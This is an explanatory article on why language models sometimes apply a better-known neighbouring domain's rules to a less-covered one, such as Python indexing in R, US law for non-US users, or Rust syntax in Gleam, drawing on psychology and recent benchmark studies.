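# When AI models apply a familiar domain's rules to a similar but different one

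## What it means to apply a neighbour's rules

Large language models learn from text that covers some subjects far more fully than others. For instance, it includes plenty of Python code but very little code in many smaller programming languages. When asked about a thinly covered subject, a model sometimes gives the answer that would be right for a similar, much better-covered one. This answer usually reads as well as a correct one.

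One line of code, valid in two languages, is enough to show the error:

```
x[-1]
```

Suppose `x` holds the values 10, 20 and 30. In Python, `x[-1]` returns 30, because a negative number in the brackets counts back from the end. In R, a language for statistics, it returns 20 and 30, because the minus sign means "leave out" and the 1 refers to the first value. *Subsetting*, a chapter of the online textbook *Advanced R*, describes this rule. In the R mailing list thread *x[0]: Can '0' be made an allowed index in R?*, Newmiller (2024) called Python's meaning "a completely different use" of negative numbers.

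Suppose someone asks a model what the line returns in R, and the model answers 30. The **target domain** is the subject of the question, here R. Its **neighbour** is a similar domain that is far more common in the model's training data, here Python. A **divergent rule** is a point on which the two differ, such as the meaning of the minus sign. An **interference error** is a wrong answer about the target domain that would be right in the neighbour, such as 30 in this example. The same terms apply to a question about the law of a small country whose larger neighbour has a similar legal system, or about a drug whose name resembles a more common drug's. A domain can be the target for one question and the neighbour for another. If the question were about a little-used statistics language modelled on R, R would be the neighbour.

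R is widely used, and a strong current model will most likely get this particular question right. This kind of mistake is more likely in subjects with much less written about them.

Applying a neighbour's rule sometimes causes a visible failure and sometimes a silent one. A Python programmer who types `len(x)` in R gets an error message, because R's function is called `length`. But `x[0]`, which returns the first element in Python, where counting starts at zero, returns an empty result in R, where counting starts at one, with no warning. Silent failures are more dangerous because the program can run to the end and produce wrong numbers. *It's Like Python But* (Shrestha, Barik and Parnin, 2018), which describes a tool for teaching R to Python users, calls both kinds "gotchas", meaning syntax that either fails in the new language or means something else there.

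### Four ways to get it wrong

Not every wrong answer about an unfamiliar subject comes from a neighbour, and it helps to keep four cases apart.

A model can give a wrong answer because it doesn't know a fact, without applying a neighbour's rules. For example, a user asks what year a certain village opened its school, and the model says 1911 when the answer is 1934. No better-known domain has rules that would make 1911 correct. If the user asked the same question about a hundred villages, the wrong years would follow no consistent pattern.

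Invention is when a model produces something that doesn't exist anywhere. For example, a model asked for R code that removes the last value from a list might write `remove_final(x)`, although no such function exists in R, Python or any of their packages. This cannot be an interference error, even if the name looks like Python, because the line would fail in Python too.

The model can also choose the wrong domain when the question names none. "What does `x[-1]` return?" has two good answers, and a model that answers 30 has assumed Python. Similarly, a tenant may ask how much notice a landlord must give without mentioning a country. In both cases the model may apply its rule perfectly, and its only mistake is assuming the wrong language or country, if the user meant a different one.

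In the remaining case, the model applies the wrong rule even though the user has named the domain. The user writes "In R, what does `x[-1]` return?" and the model still answers 30, just as it did when the question didn't specify a language. Asking which language the user meant would have solved the earlier problem, but it doesn't help here because the question already names R.

Ignorance and interference are harder to separate than these examples suggest. A model that never learned R's rule may fall back on Python's, so that it is both ignorant of R and misled by Python. Another model may have learned R's rule and state it correctly when asked, yet still write code that breaks it. A single wrong answer looks the same in both cases. The direction of the errors does distinguish interference from ignorance alone, because ignorance alone gives no reason for wrong answers to cluster around the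 neighbour's rule.

### When a wrong answer counts as borrowed

It takes many questions to tell whether a model's errors lean toward the neighbour's rule, because a model that guesses blindly will sometimes match that rule by luck. Wrong answers count as interference only if they are right under the neighbour's rule more often than chance predicts. The **interference share** is the fraction of wrong answers on divergent rules that are interference errors, and it has to be compared with the fraction that chance would give.

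In an invented example, a tester writes 200 questions, each about a rule that differs between the two domains. Each question has four options: the correct answer, the answer that would be correct in the neighbouring domain, and two that are wrong in both. The model gets 140 right. Of its 60 wrong answers, 48 follow the neighbour's rule.

The neighbour's answer accounts for 48 of the 60 errors, an interference share of 80%. If the errors were random, they would spread evenly over the three wrong options, and about 20 of them, or 33%, would land on the neighbour's answer. Luck is a poor explanation for the difference, because the standard deviation of the count would be √(60 × ⅓ × ⅔), or about 3.7, and 48 is more than seven standard deviations above 20.

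Some of the 48 errors on the neighbour's option were probably guesses. Another 12 errors fell on the two options that are wrong everywhere, which is six on each if they split evenly. Random guessing should put about six on the neighbour's option too, so a fair estimate for the 60 errors is 42 borrowed answers and 18 guesses.

The arithmetic assumes that the three wrong options are equally tempting to someone who knows nothing of the neighbour, and a tester can easily break this assumption. If the two fillers are silly, a guesser will tend to pick the neighbour's answer because it is the only plausible wrong option, and the share will rise without any interference. Two hundred questions are also much weaker evidence than the standard deviation suggests if they test only ten rules, twenty times each, because a model that has one rule wrong will probably miss all twenty questions on it.

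A model that writes its own code in a free-form answer can fail in countless ways, so it is unlikely to match a neighbour's rules by accident, and even a few matches are good evidence. But it may be unclear which neighbour they match. As *five kinds of r language subscripts* (2008) points out, scripting languages usually count back from the end, and Perl does so just as Python does. An answer of 30 to the R question is therefore evidence that the model applied a convention shared by several languages. The reason to suspect Python in particular is that the model has seen much more of it.

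The interference share also doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. A model that makes five errors in 200 answers, all of them matching the neighbour's rules, has an interference share of 100% but is still far more useful than the model in the example. The share should therefore be reported with the error rate. In the example, 30% of answers were wrong, and 80% of those wrong answers matched the neighbour's rules.

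Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. If the model in the example had given 95% confidence on all 200 questions, it would have been badly calibrated on them, because it got only 70% right.

### The same error in people

Psychologists studied this kind of mistake long before language models existed. They call any effect of old knowledge on a new task transfer. It is **positive transfer** when knowledge of one domain helps performance in another, and **negative transfer** when it harms it. Similarity between the domains seems to produce both.

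In 1949 the American psychologist Charles Osgood disputed a law he found in most textbooks of the day, that interference increases with the similarity between two things learned. He argued that the law can't hold in the extreme case, because repeating the same lesson involves the greatest possible similarity, and repetition is how people learn. To resolve the problem, he distinguished similarity in the stimulus, meaning what the learner sees, from similarity in the response, meaning what the learner has to produce.

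One of the experiments Osgood drew on used pairs of nonsense syllables. People first learned to answer *req* with *kiv*. Learning to answer *reb* with *kiv* was then easier for them than for a control group, because the cue was similar and the answer was the same. Learning to answer *req* with *vor* was harder, because a familiar cue now had a different answer. He combined many such results into a three-dimensional surface, with stimulus similarity on one axis, response similarity on another, and help or harm as the height. The surface is flat where the stimuli have nothing in common, because earlier learning makes no difference there. As the stimuli become more alike, earlier learning has a larger effect, and whether it helps or harms depends on the responses.

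On this account, an identical cue that requires a different answer does the most harm, and `x[-1]` is exactly such a case. The account also explains why a close neighbour's rules can help on most questions and mislead on a few. However, the evidence came mostly from short laboratory tasks, and Osgood admitted that the part of the surface for directly opposed responses was hypothetical. A later revision identified the treatment of negative transfer as the surface's main defect.

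A Spanish speaker learning English might say "I have twenty years" for "I am twenty", putting English words into a construction that is correct in Spanish. Linguists call this language transfer, or interference when it leads to mistakes. Larry Selinker published a paper called "Language Transfer" in 1969, and researchers who study how people learn to program still cite him, as in *Tapping into the Natural Language System with Artificial Languages when Learning Programming* (2024).

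In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents, describes a bus driver in Wales who in 1982 took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. The top deck struck a low railway bridge and six people died. Reason counts this as the intrusion of a strong habit. A related error is misapplying a good rule. During a flu epidemic, a family doctor who has been right to treat fever as a sign of flu sees a child with a fever, assumes it is flu, and misses the signs of meningitis.

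Reason sees one general tendency behind both. When people lack something they need to act correctly, such as attention, knowledge or clear information, they fall back on a response that is "frequent, familiar and appropriate for the context". He calls this sensible when people have to guess, since what has often worked before will probably work again.

Reason's phrase for such errors is "strong-but-wrong". The Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors*, a guide from an American patient-safety charity, explains it as behaviour in keeping with past practice rather than with present circumstances. A table of Reason's, which the blog post *Human Error* (2005) reproduces, adds a contrast that matters here. Errors of habit and of misapplied rules are largely predictable, while errors from a lack of knowledge vary. That is the same distinction as the one between wrong answers that gather on the neighbour's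 rule and wrong answers that scatter. (Reason also has a category called "interference errors", but he means crosstalk between two tasks, as when a man who has just put down the telephone greets a visitor with "Smith speaking".)

Something close to an interference share has also been measured in people. *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* describes an experiment where participants learned two rules for picking a target on a screen and had to use the second only where the first did not apply. No on-screen cue showed which rule applied. On trials that called for the first rule, 76% of errors were the answers the second rule would have given. Each rule applied on half of the trials, so people can confuse two rules even when neither is much more familiar than the other. However, we can't tell whether 76% is above chance without knowing how many wrong targets a guesser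 could have picked.

The closest human parallel to the coding errors of language models is an experienced programmer learning a second language. In a 2018 study, Shrestha and colleagues gave 20 graduate students who knew Python but not R a short test before and after a lesson. None could identify the code that selects the first row of an R table before the lesson, but all could afterwards. The students also thought aloud during the lesson. Of their remarks about transfer, 66.4% were about R differing from Python or upsetting an expectation, while 18.9% were about something that carried over. The lesson pointed out the traps, which must have raised the first figure.

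In *Here We Go Again*, Shrestha, Botta and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence from ordinary work on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions. For each of 15 pairs of programming languages, they took 30 posts in which the writer explicitly connected one language with the other. Two of the researchers then used the answer the writer had accepted to judge whether the assumption behind the question was correct. They judged it incorrect in 276 of the 450 posts, or 61%.

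People post on Stack Overflow when they are stuck, so the researchers warn that the 61% figure does not mean programmers hold wrong assumptions 61% of the time. Still, the error appeared in every pair of languages they looked at. Kotlin and Java had the most, with wrong assumptions in 24 of 30 posts, while Java and C# had 14. Kotlin runs alongside Java and shares much of its design, so a Java programmer has good reason to expect the rules to match, and often they do. One poster guessed from Java that Kotlin would work out a variable's type unaided, and was right. But Java lets other classes extend a class unless the programmer forbids it, while Kotlin requires the programmer to allow it first.

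Shrestha and colleagues also interviewed 16 professional programmers who had recently changed languages. One, who had moved from R to Python, described typing `a[1]` to get the first item, which in Python is `a[0]`, and then losing five minutes over results that made no sense. Others complained about features with no counterpart in any language they knew. A C# programmer called the part of Rust that checks how a program uses memory "very alien". He had no familiar rule to misapply and knew that he didn't understand the feature, whereas the programmer who typed `a[1]` had no warning that R's rule was wrong in Python.

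The parallel with models has limits. These programmers knew one language before they met another, whereas a language model learns both during the same training, from unequal amounts of text. People also confuse the names of drugs, which hospitals have long had to manage. Models' errors follow the same pattern as people's, but this doesn't show that they have the same causes.

### Negative transfer in machine learning

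Machine-learning researchers use the same vocabulary with a stricter meaning. Let *T* be the training data from the target domain, *S* the data from another domain, the source, and *A* the training method. Write *R* for the expected error of the resulting model on the target domain. Transfer is negative when

R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)),

that is, when a model that learned from both sets of data makes more errors on the target than a model that learned from the target data alone. If it makes fewer, transfer is positive.

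The effect is often helpful between programming languages. *Cross-Lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested models on five tasks, including writing and repairing code, in between 10 and 41 languages. It focused on low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data. Training on a different language gave significantly better results than using a model with no training for the task, though that is an easier baseline to beat than the one in the definition. Kotlin and JavaScript were excellent languages to train on, although Kotlin also belongs to the pair that misled the most programmers in the Stack Overflow sample.

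Transfer can be positive even when a model makes interference errors, because transfer is defined by total performance and an interference error concerns a single rule. Suppose a test of a small language has 1,000 questions, 900 on rules that it shares with its neighbour and 100 on divergent rules. A model trained only on the small language gets 40% of each kind right, or 400 in all. Adding the neighbour's data raises its accuracy to 90% on the shared rules but lowers it to 20% on the divergent ones, for a total of 810 + 20 = 830. Transfer is strongly positive, and a benchmark that reported only the total would show a gain of 43 percentage points, even though accuracy on the divergent rules has halved.

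## Assuming the familiar domain when the question names none

If a question doesn't name a country, as in the tenant's question about a landlord's notice, a model can ask which country applies, compare several, answer in general terms, or pick one. If it picks one without saying so, the tenant may get an accurate account of another country's law.

Such a question has no single correct answer to mark the model against, so researchers can't calculate an interference share. They can measure which country the answers assume. (Something similar happens with code, where models tend to write Python if nobody names a language.)

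A wrong guess about the country can be hard to tell from an interference error. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a Canadian business magazine's report that accountants were correcting AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. The chatbot could have given the same bad advice because the taxpayers never mentioned Canada and it assumed the wrong country, or because it applied US rules even though they had mentioned Canada.

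### Language as a stand-in for country

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". They removed anything that pointed to a place, including the names of agencies and statutes, and a bilingual researcher wrote every prompt in both English and Mandarin Chinese. Four models from US developers and three from Chinese developers answered each prompt under three conditions: no added instruction, an instruction to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely, and an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 answers.

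One bilingual annotator labelled all the answers by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. An answer counted as American if it named the United States or relied on American institutions such as the Internal Revenue Service. Answers that compared countries or stayed general had their own labels. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 125. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people always agree, was 0.78. About one label in six is therefore open to dispute, too few to explain the gaps between the languages.

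When the instruction required a single answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts used a US framework and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts used a Chinese framework. The table gives the figures for all three conditions.

| Instruction | Developers | English prompts: US framework | Chinese prompts: Chinese framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | US | 29.2% | 42.9% |
| None added | Chinese | 16.1% | 61.7% |
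| Be helpful and concise | US | 30.0% | 44.6% |
| Be helpful and concise | Chinese | 18.9% | 46.1% |
| Give only one answer | US | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| Give only one answer | Chinese | 81.1% | 46.1% |

Telling the models to give only one answer had a much larger effect in English. Across all seven models, it tripled the share of answers about the US to English prompts, from about 24% with no added instruction to 74.5%. The share of answers about China to Chinese prompts barely changed, from 51% to 53%. Without the instruction, nearly half of the answers to English prompts compared several countries, and another quarter stayed general. Few people tell a chatbot to give only one answer, so 74.5% is a poor estimate of what ordinary users would see. It's better evidence of which country the models choose when they have to pick one.

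The size of the effect varied a lot among the seven models, but its direction was the same in all of them under every condition. Across the three conditions combined, GPT-5.4 used a US framework for 25.0% of English prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 43.3%, Llama 3.1 8B for 49.4% and Gemini 3 Flash for 53.9%. Among the Chinese-developed models, Qwen3-8B used a Chinese framework for 37.8% of Chinese prompts, DeepSeek-Chat for 47.8% and Qwen3.5-9B for 68.3%. The language of the prompt mattered more than the model's origin. No US-developed model used a US framework for more than 2.2% of Chinese prompts, and when required to give one answer, the Chinese-developed models chose US law for English prompts even more often than the US-developed models did.

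Wang and Suresh don't claim that language alone causes the difference. A translated prompt differs in wording as well as in language, and companies may add hidden instructions or adjust their models for particular regions. The prompts are also bare phrases, whereas a real user would often mention a currency or a city that indicates the country.

The figure is lower for real questions. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WildSEEK*, collected 3,077 information-seeking questions that people had asked chatbots in English, and used another model to judge the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. About 9% of answers fell back on American laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the question called for them, and 13% did with web search on. Many of the questions, such as one about foods high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere, so the rate must be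 higher among questions where the country matters.

### American answers in other languages

When a question about taxes names no country, the United States is a plausible guess if the question is in English but a much worse one if it is in Korean. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a test of whether models assume the United States even when the language makes it a poor guess.

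The question set began with about a dozen questions whose answers are definite but vary from place to place. It grew to 44, including "What is the legal drinking age?" and "When does the fiscal year start?" Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of each language. The translations could not reveal the country, so in Hebrew, for example, annotators used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", which would have identified Israel. A second annotator checked each translation and answer. Each question has an answer for each of 49 pairings of a language and a country, which makes 2,156 answers in total.

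Mor-Lan and colleagues put the questions to 32 models with no instructions. Simply counting American answers would mislead, because the American answer is sometimes also the local one. They therefore calculated

B = P(observed) − P(expected),

where P(observed) is the share of questions on which the model's response included the US answer, and P(expected) is the share on which a randomly chosen country that speaks the language would have the same answer as the US. Across the 11 languages other than English, the averages were 50% and 26%, an excess of 24 percentage points. Individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

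The 50% sounds worse than it is, because it includes every response that offers the US answer as correct, even alongside other answers. In the largest group, 17.5% of all responses, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. Only 6.5% replaced the local answer with the American one. For example, when asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model gave the date of the US Constitution. In another 8.7%, the model picked whichever local option matched the American one. For example, 911 is the right emergency number for a Spanish speaker in Mexico but not for one in Spain.

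Some of the 17.5% may not be errors. Mor-Lan and colleagues give the example of a model asked in Korean for "my" international phone code. It replied that the code depends on the user's location and listed Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan. That seems a sensible reply to a vague question. Such a reply would show bias only if the US appeared in these lists much more often than other foreign countries, which the score doesn't measure.

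The same problem affects the comparison between base models, which have learned only to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. Mor-Lan and colleagues tested both versions of several open models, after showing each three sample questions unrelated to place, such as 2 + 2. The instruction-tuned versions had more US bias in every model family. They also gave more answers per question, and the two increases were strongly correlated (0.95). Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches models to offer a variety of answers, usually by adding the United States. But a longer list is more likely to include any given country, so part of the increase in US bias probably comes from the scoring. Tuning also tended to reduce the imbalance among countries that share a language, perhaps because a model that lists several countries is less likely to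 leave out the small ones.

Mor-Lan and colleagues scored each country by comparing how often the models' answers fitted it with how often they should have, with 1 as neutral. The score rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in the number of speakers, and population accounted for 41% of the variation between countries. In Spanish, the models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English, they under-represented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

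LocQA's law questions had an excess of only 5 points, against 30 for its questions about the state and the country. This is weak evidence that models are careful with law, because the law category has only three questions and their local answers matched the American ones 54% of the time, which leaves less room for an excess. The other category also includes the drinking age and parental leave, which are surely matters of law.

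### Is a default reasonable?

People leave out what seems obvious to them, and a listener fills it in. If most people who ask about taxes in English live in the United States, an American answer will be right more often than any other, and it will save them from having to answer a tiresome question about where they live. On this view, the model is making a good guess when it assumes the question is about American taxes.

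The argument doesn't justify American answers in Korean or Indonesian, since few speakers of those languages live in the United States. It is stronger for Chinese, because most Chinese speakers live in China. But the relevant population is the people who ask a particular chatbot a particular kind of question. If a company doesn't offer its chatbot in mainland China, most of its Chinese-speaking users will live elsewhere. Wang and Suresh point to immigrants and international students, who often write in the language they find easiest. These people also have more reason than most to ask how the local unemployment insurance works.

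A default that is right for 90% of users is wrong every time for the other 10%, rather than one time in ten for everyone.

Whether to ask depends on what a mistake would cost. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the best result the model can expect once it has the user's reply, minus the best it can expect without asking:

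V = E[max E(U | reply)] − max E(U),

where U is how useful the answer is to the user and each maximum is taken over the answers the model could give. A question is worth asking when V exceeds the trouble of replying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that being asked which country they live in causes a user 1 unit of trouble, acting on the wrong country's rule causes 50, and 90% of users live in the default country. Silently assuming the default causes an average of 10% × 50 = 5 units of trouble per user, while asking causes 1. Assuming the default causes less trouble than asking only if more than 98% of users live in the default country.

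The model can also answer at once and begin with "In the United States". Say that reading those words costs 0.05 units, and that nine out of ten people who live elsewhere notice them and ask again, at a cost of 1. The average cost is then

0.05 + 10% × (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.64,

which is less than the cost of asking. If only half of the users live in the default country, the same sum comes to 3.0, and asking is better. With these numbers the switch comes at about 84%.

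Different numbers would change these thresholds, and for a trivial matter such as paper size it may be fine to guess the country without saying so. But the argument from the majority only supports answering for the most likely country first. It gives almost no support to leaving out the country's name, because naming it takes so little effort.

Stating the scope works only if the user notices and understands it. An American will know that an answer mentioning the IRS is about the United States, but someone who arrived last month may not. Wang and Suresh recommend naming the assumed country at the beginning. They also warn that answers covering many countries become hard to read, and that frequent clarifying questions burden newcomers who don't yet know the local terms.

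Asking users questions first can also make them more likely to accept a flawed response. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday choices, such as buying a smart lock, with a simulated assistant. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. This group was more satisfied, but spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for the other group. Some responses broke a requirement stated in the task, for example by scheduling installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these flawed responses unchanged, while the others accepted 39%.

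People accepted 60% of flawed responses when the flaw was in a part of the task that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Similarly, a user who has just told a chatbot that she lives in Canada may be less likely to check that the answer is about Canada, though the experiment didn't test this. People also accepted more of the correct responses after answering questions, so part of the effect may be that the responses suited them better.

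The check would still be worth making, because models sometimes apply the wrong country's law even after the user has named the right country. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models on news and asked them 1,700 questions, such as which agency publishes the census, each about two countries where the answers differ. Although the prompt named the country, their 3-billion-parameter model shifted towards the right answer for both countries in only 21% of pairs, or 24% if its training articles had carried labels showing where they came from. Today's leading models are far larger and probably do much better.

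Some systems make it as easy as possible for users to say where they are. The legal assistant in Yao, Zhang and Huang's *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (2025) has users select their location before it answers anything. Other systems avoid asking. When a London reporter for The Verge tested how chatbots respond to a person in crisis, ChatGPT and Gemini gave suitable British helplines unprompted. When the reporter used a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, the helplines changed to match.

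An assistant could also look for clues in earlier conversations, although they may be hard to find. *LUCid* (2026), a test of this kind of memory, includes questions where an old chat only indirectly reveals a relevant detail about the user, such as their country or age. The relevant chat scored as closer in meaning to the question than a random chat only 51% of the time, about the same as chance.

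The location of a user's internet connection shows where they are, but another country's rules may apply to their question. For example, an Australian working in London who asks when her tax return is due could mean her Australian return or her UK one.

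## Borrowed rules in programming languages

Borrowed rules are easier to see in code than in everyday questions, because programmers usually name the language they want and a computer can check much of the answer. The harm depends largely on how soon someone notices the error. If a model writes the whole program in the wrong language, the user can see it at a glance. If it uses the right language but borrows syntax that doesn't exist there, the compiler, which checks code and translates it for the machine, rejects the program. If it borrows something that is valid in both languages but has a different meaning in each, the program runs and gives a wrong result.

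Low-resource languages can still have many users. In a survey of how well models write code in less common languages, Joel, Wu and Fard (2024) class both Lua and Rust as low-resource, but report 1.6 million developers for Lua and 3.5 million for Rust.

### Code in the wrong language

One prompt asked for "a java function" to find the last two digits of a factorial and supplied the opening lines of a Java class. A version of CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, answered in Python. It also wrote three tests, and its function fails two of them.

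*Programming Language Confusion* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2025) reports how often ten models, all now superseded, wrote code in the requested language. The tasks covered 16 languages, and software identified the language of each answer. In the main test, which covered 13 languages, the share of programs in the requested language ranged from 74.3% for StarCoder2 to 97.6% for Qwen2.5. StarCoder2 is a specialized coding model and Qwen2.5 is a general one, so training mainly on code did not prevent these errors. The identification software was right 98.2% of the time on a validation sample, so some of Qwen2.5's few errors may be the software's.

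In the study by Moumoula and colleagues, Python was the most common wrong language for five of the models, Java for four and JavaScript for one, so their description of Python as a "universal attractor" is too strong. Models also drifted between similar languages, such as from C# to Java or from TypeScript to JavaScript. The TypeScript figure needs some caution, because TypeScript is JavaScript with added type annotations, and a short program without annotations can be valid in both.

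Depending on the model, 92% to 99% of the wrong-language programs obeyed the grammar of the language they were actually in. They did worse when run. StarCoder2's programs passed at least one test 39–76% of the time when they were in the right language and 21–63% of the time when they weren't. The switch may not have caused the drop, since harder problems could make a model more likely both to switch languages and to fail the tests.

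Moumoula and colleagues describe the prompts' instructions as explicit but also blame the errors on a lack of explicit cues, so it is unclear how plainly the prompts named the language. If some prompts only hinted at the language through the first line of a function, part of the drift was a wrong guess about what the user wanted. On another set of problems, where every prompt included the language's name as a keyword, seven of the ten models used the right language more than 99% of the time. StarCoder2 reached 93.1%, compared with 71.6% on similar problems in the main test. When translating a program from one named language to another, all ten models scored above 98%.

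Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision so it can run on a smaller computer, made the errors more common. The table gives the percentage of programs in the requested language.

| Model | Main test, full precision | Main test, quantized | With keyword, full precision | With keyword, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B | 74.3 | 51.9 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5 | 65.1 | 99.5 | 98.7 |
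| CodeLlama 13B | 87.0 | 73.6 | 96.0 | 84.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.1 | 86.1 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

When the prompt included a keyword, quantization barely hurt Llama and Mistral, but StarCoder2 still dropped by 24 percentage points. The quantized models came from Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, and differences in how Ollama presents prompts may explain some of the gap.

### Syntax that the compiler rejects

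Suppose a shop needs a line of code that reports whether an item is in stock. In Rust, a programmer can write:

```
if count > 0 { "in stock" } else { "sold out" }
```

Gleam is a newer language that looks a lot like Rust, but it has no `if` expression of this kind, and its compiler rejects the line. The correct Gleam is:

```
case count > 0 {
  True -> "in stock"
  False -> "sold out"
}
```

In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) tested how well models write two new languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Gleam reached version 1 in March 2024, and MoonBit's compiler became available that December. The researchers had ChatGPT draft translations of 736 problems into both languages, then corrected the drafts by hand. They gave GPT-4o, o3-mini and two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models ten attempts at each problem in nine languages. The prompt described a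 function and gave its first line, and the model had to write the rest.

The table shows the results for the 227 hardest problems. The number of public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, gives a rough idea of how much code in each language could have been in the models' training data.

| Language | GitHub projects | Programs that passed all tests, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
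| Python | 21,500,000 | 70–89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59–86% |
| R | 981,000 | 40–80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 55–69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 27–84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 45–73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 28–52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0–1% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1% |

These models learned from text that mostly predates Gleam and MoonBit. Later models have had more of both languages to learn from, so the last two rows show how a model handles a language it has hardly seen, but are weak evidence of how well today's models write Gleam.

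Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors. They made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and as much as 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In the better-known languages, syntax errors typically made up under 10% of failures, though the share was about 30% in Java, which requires a lot of punctuation and boilerplate.

Syntax errors alone don't prove that the models borrowed rules from another language, because code can break Gleam's grammar without following Rust's or any other language's. A model might have invented the syntax, or it might have learned syntax that MoonBit has since dropped. Testing for borrowing would require checking whether the rejected lines are valid in another language, but Giagnorio and colleagues only sorted failures by whether the code broke the grammar.

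Models also make mostly syntax errors in some languages that have no close relative to borrow rules from. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested five models on languages designed to be strange. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single character. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play script.

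The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the five strange languages, the best score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 with up to five attempts and error messages after each. Between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare failed before the program could start. Its Whitespace programs often contained visible characters, which one could call a habit borrowed from all other languages rather than from one in particular. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, more of the programs ran, and logic errors outnumbered syntax errors.

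Models do seem to learn a programming language more easily from examples when they already know a related one. In earlier work on Pyth, a language derived from Python, showing a model some solved problems raised its accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra found that three solved examples added an average of only 0.8 percentage points in the five languages they tested. They attribute the difference to knowledge of Python, which is plausible, but the five languages are also much harder for both people and models to write in.

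More direct evidence of borrowing is mostly single examples. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) quotes Blinn and colleagues, who found that models writing in Hazel, a small research language, were "often borrowing syntactic forms and library functions" from OCaml and Elm, two better-known languages. It also shows code that Google's Gemma 3 wrote in Triton, a language for programming graphics processors. Gemma tried to read a value from memory with `a[index]`, which is valid in Python but not in Triton. OpenAI's o1 and o3 did not make this mistake.

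### Borrowing that works

Borrowed syntax is often correct, and a benchmark then counts it as a success. For a MoonBit function that calculates the volume of a cube, one answer that passed was:

```
return l * l * l;
```

The same line works in Java and Rust, so a model can write it without knowing any MoonBit. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that this explains why models passed 5% to 20% of the easier problems in the two new languages but almost none of the hard ones.

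The results for Lua and R may be another case of positive transfer. Lua has about half as many GitHub projects as R, yet the models scored higher in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that this is because Lua is more like Python. They call the advantage consistent, but on the hardest problems o3-mini scored 80% in R and 69% in Lua.

Similarity to Python can't be the whole explanation. The same model scored higher in Haskell than in Lua on all three sets of problems, although Haskell is less like Python and has fewer projects. Lua also has few rules to learn. The number of projects, however, is only a crude measure of how much code a model has read.

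### Teaching a model a new language

Giagnorio and colleagues also tried several ways to improve the models' Gleam and MoonBit code. The one that needed the fewest resources was adding help to the prompt, either five solved examples similar to the problem or relevant passages from the language's documentation. To find the passages, another model planned a solution, wrote a search query for each step and summarized the results.

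The researchers also trained the models further. Fine-tuning used functions paired with descriptions of what they do, totaling 3.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for Gleam and 0.5 million for MoonBit. Further pre-training, which continued the original process of learning to predict text, could also use whole files and documentation, bringing the totals to 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit.

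Further pre-training has a drawback. It works best on a base model, which isn't good at following instructions, and it can damage a model that already follows them. Giagnorio and colleagues got around this by calculating

W = Wₖ + (Wᵢ − W_b),

where W_b is the set of weights in the base model, Wᵢ the weights in the developer's instruction-following version of it, and Wₖ the weights in the base model after further pre-training on the new language. The bracket is the change that instruction training made. Adding it to Wₖ gives a model that knows the language and also follows instructions, at almost no cost, because the calculation is only subtraction and addition.

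These are the results for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on the hardest problems:

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Documentation in the prompt | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-training plus instruction weights | 26.1% | 32.6% |

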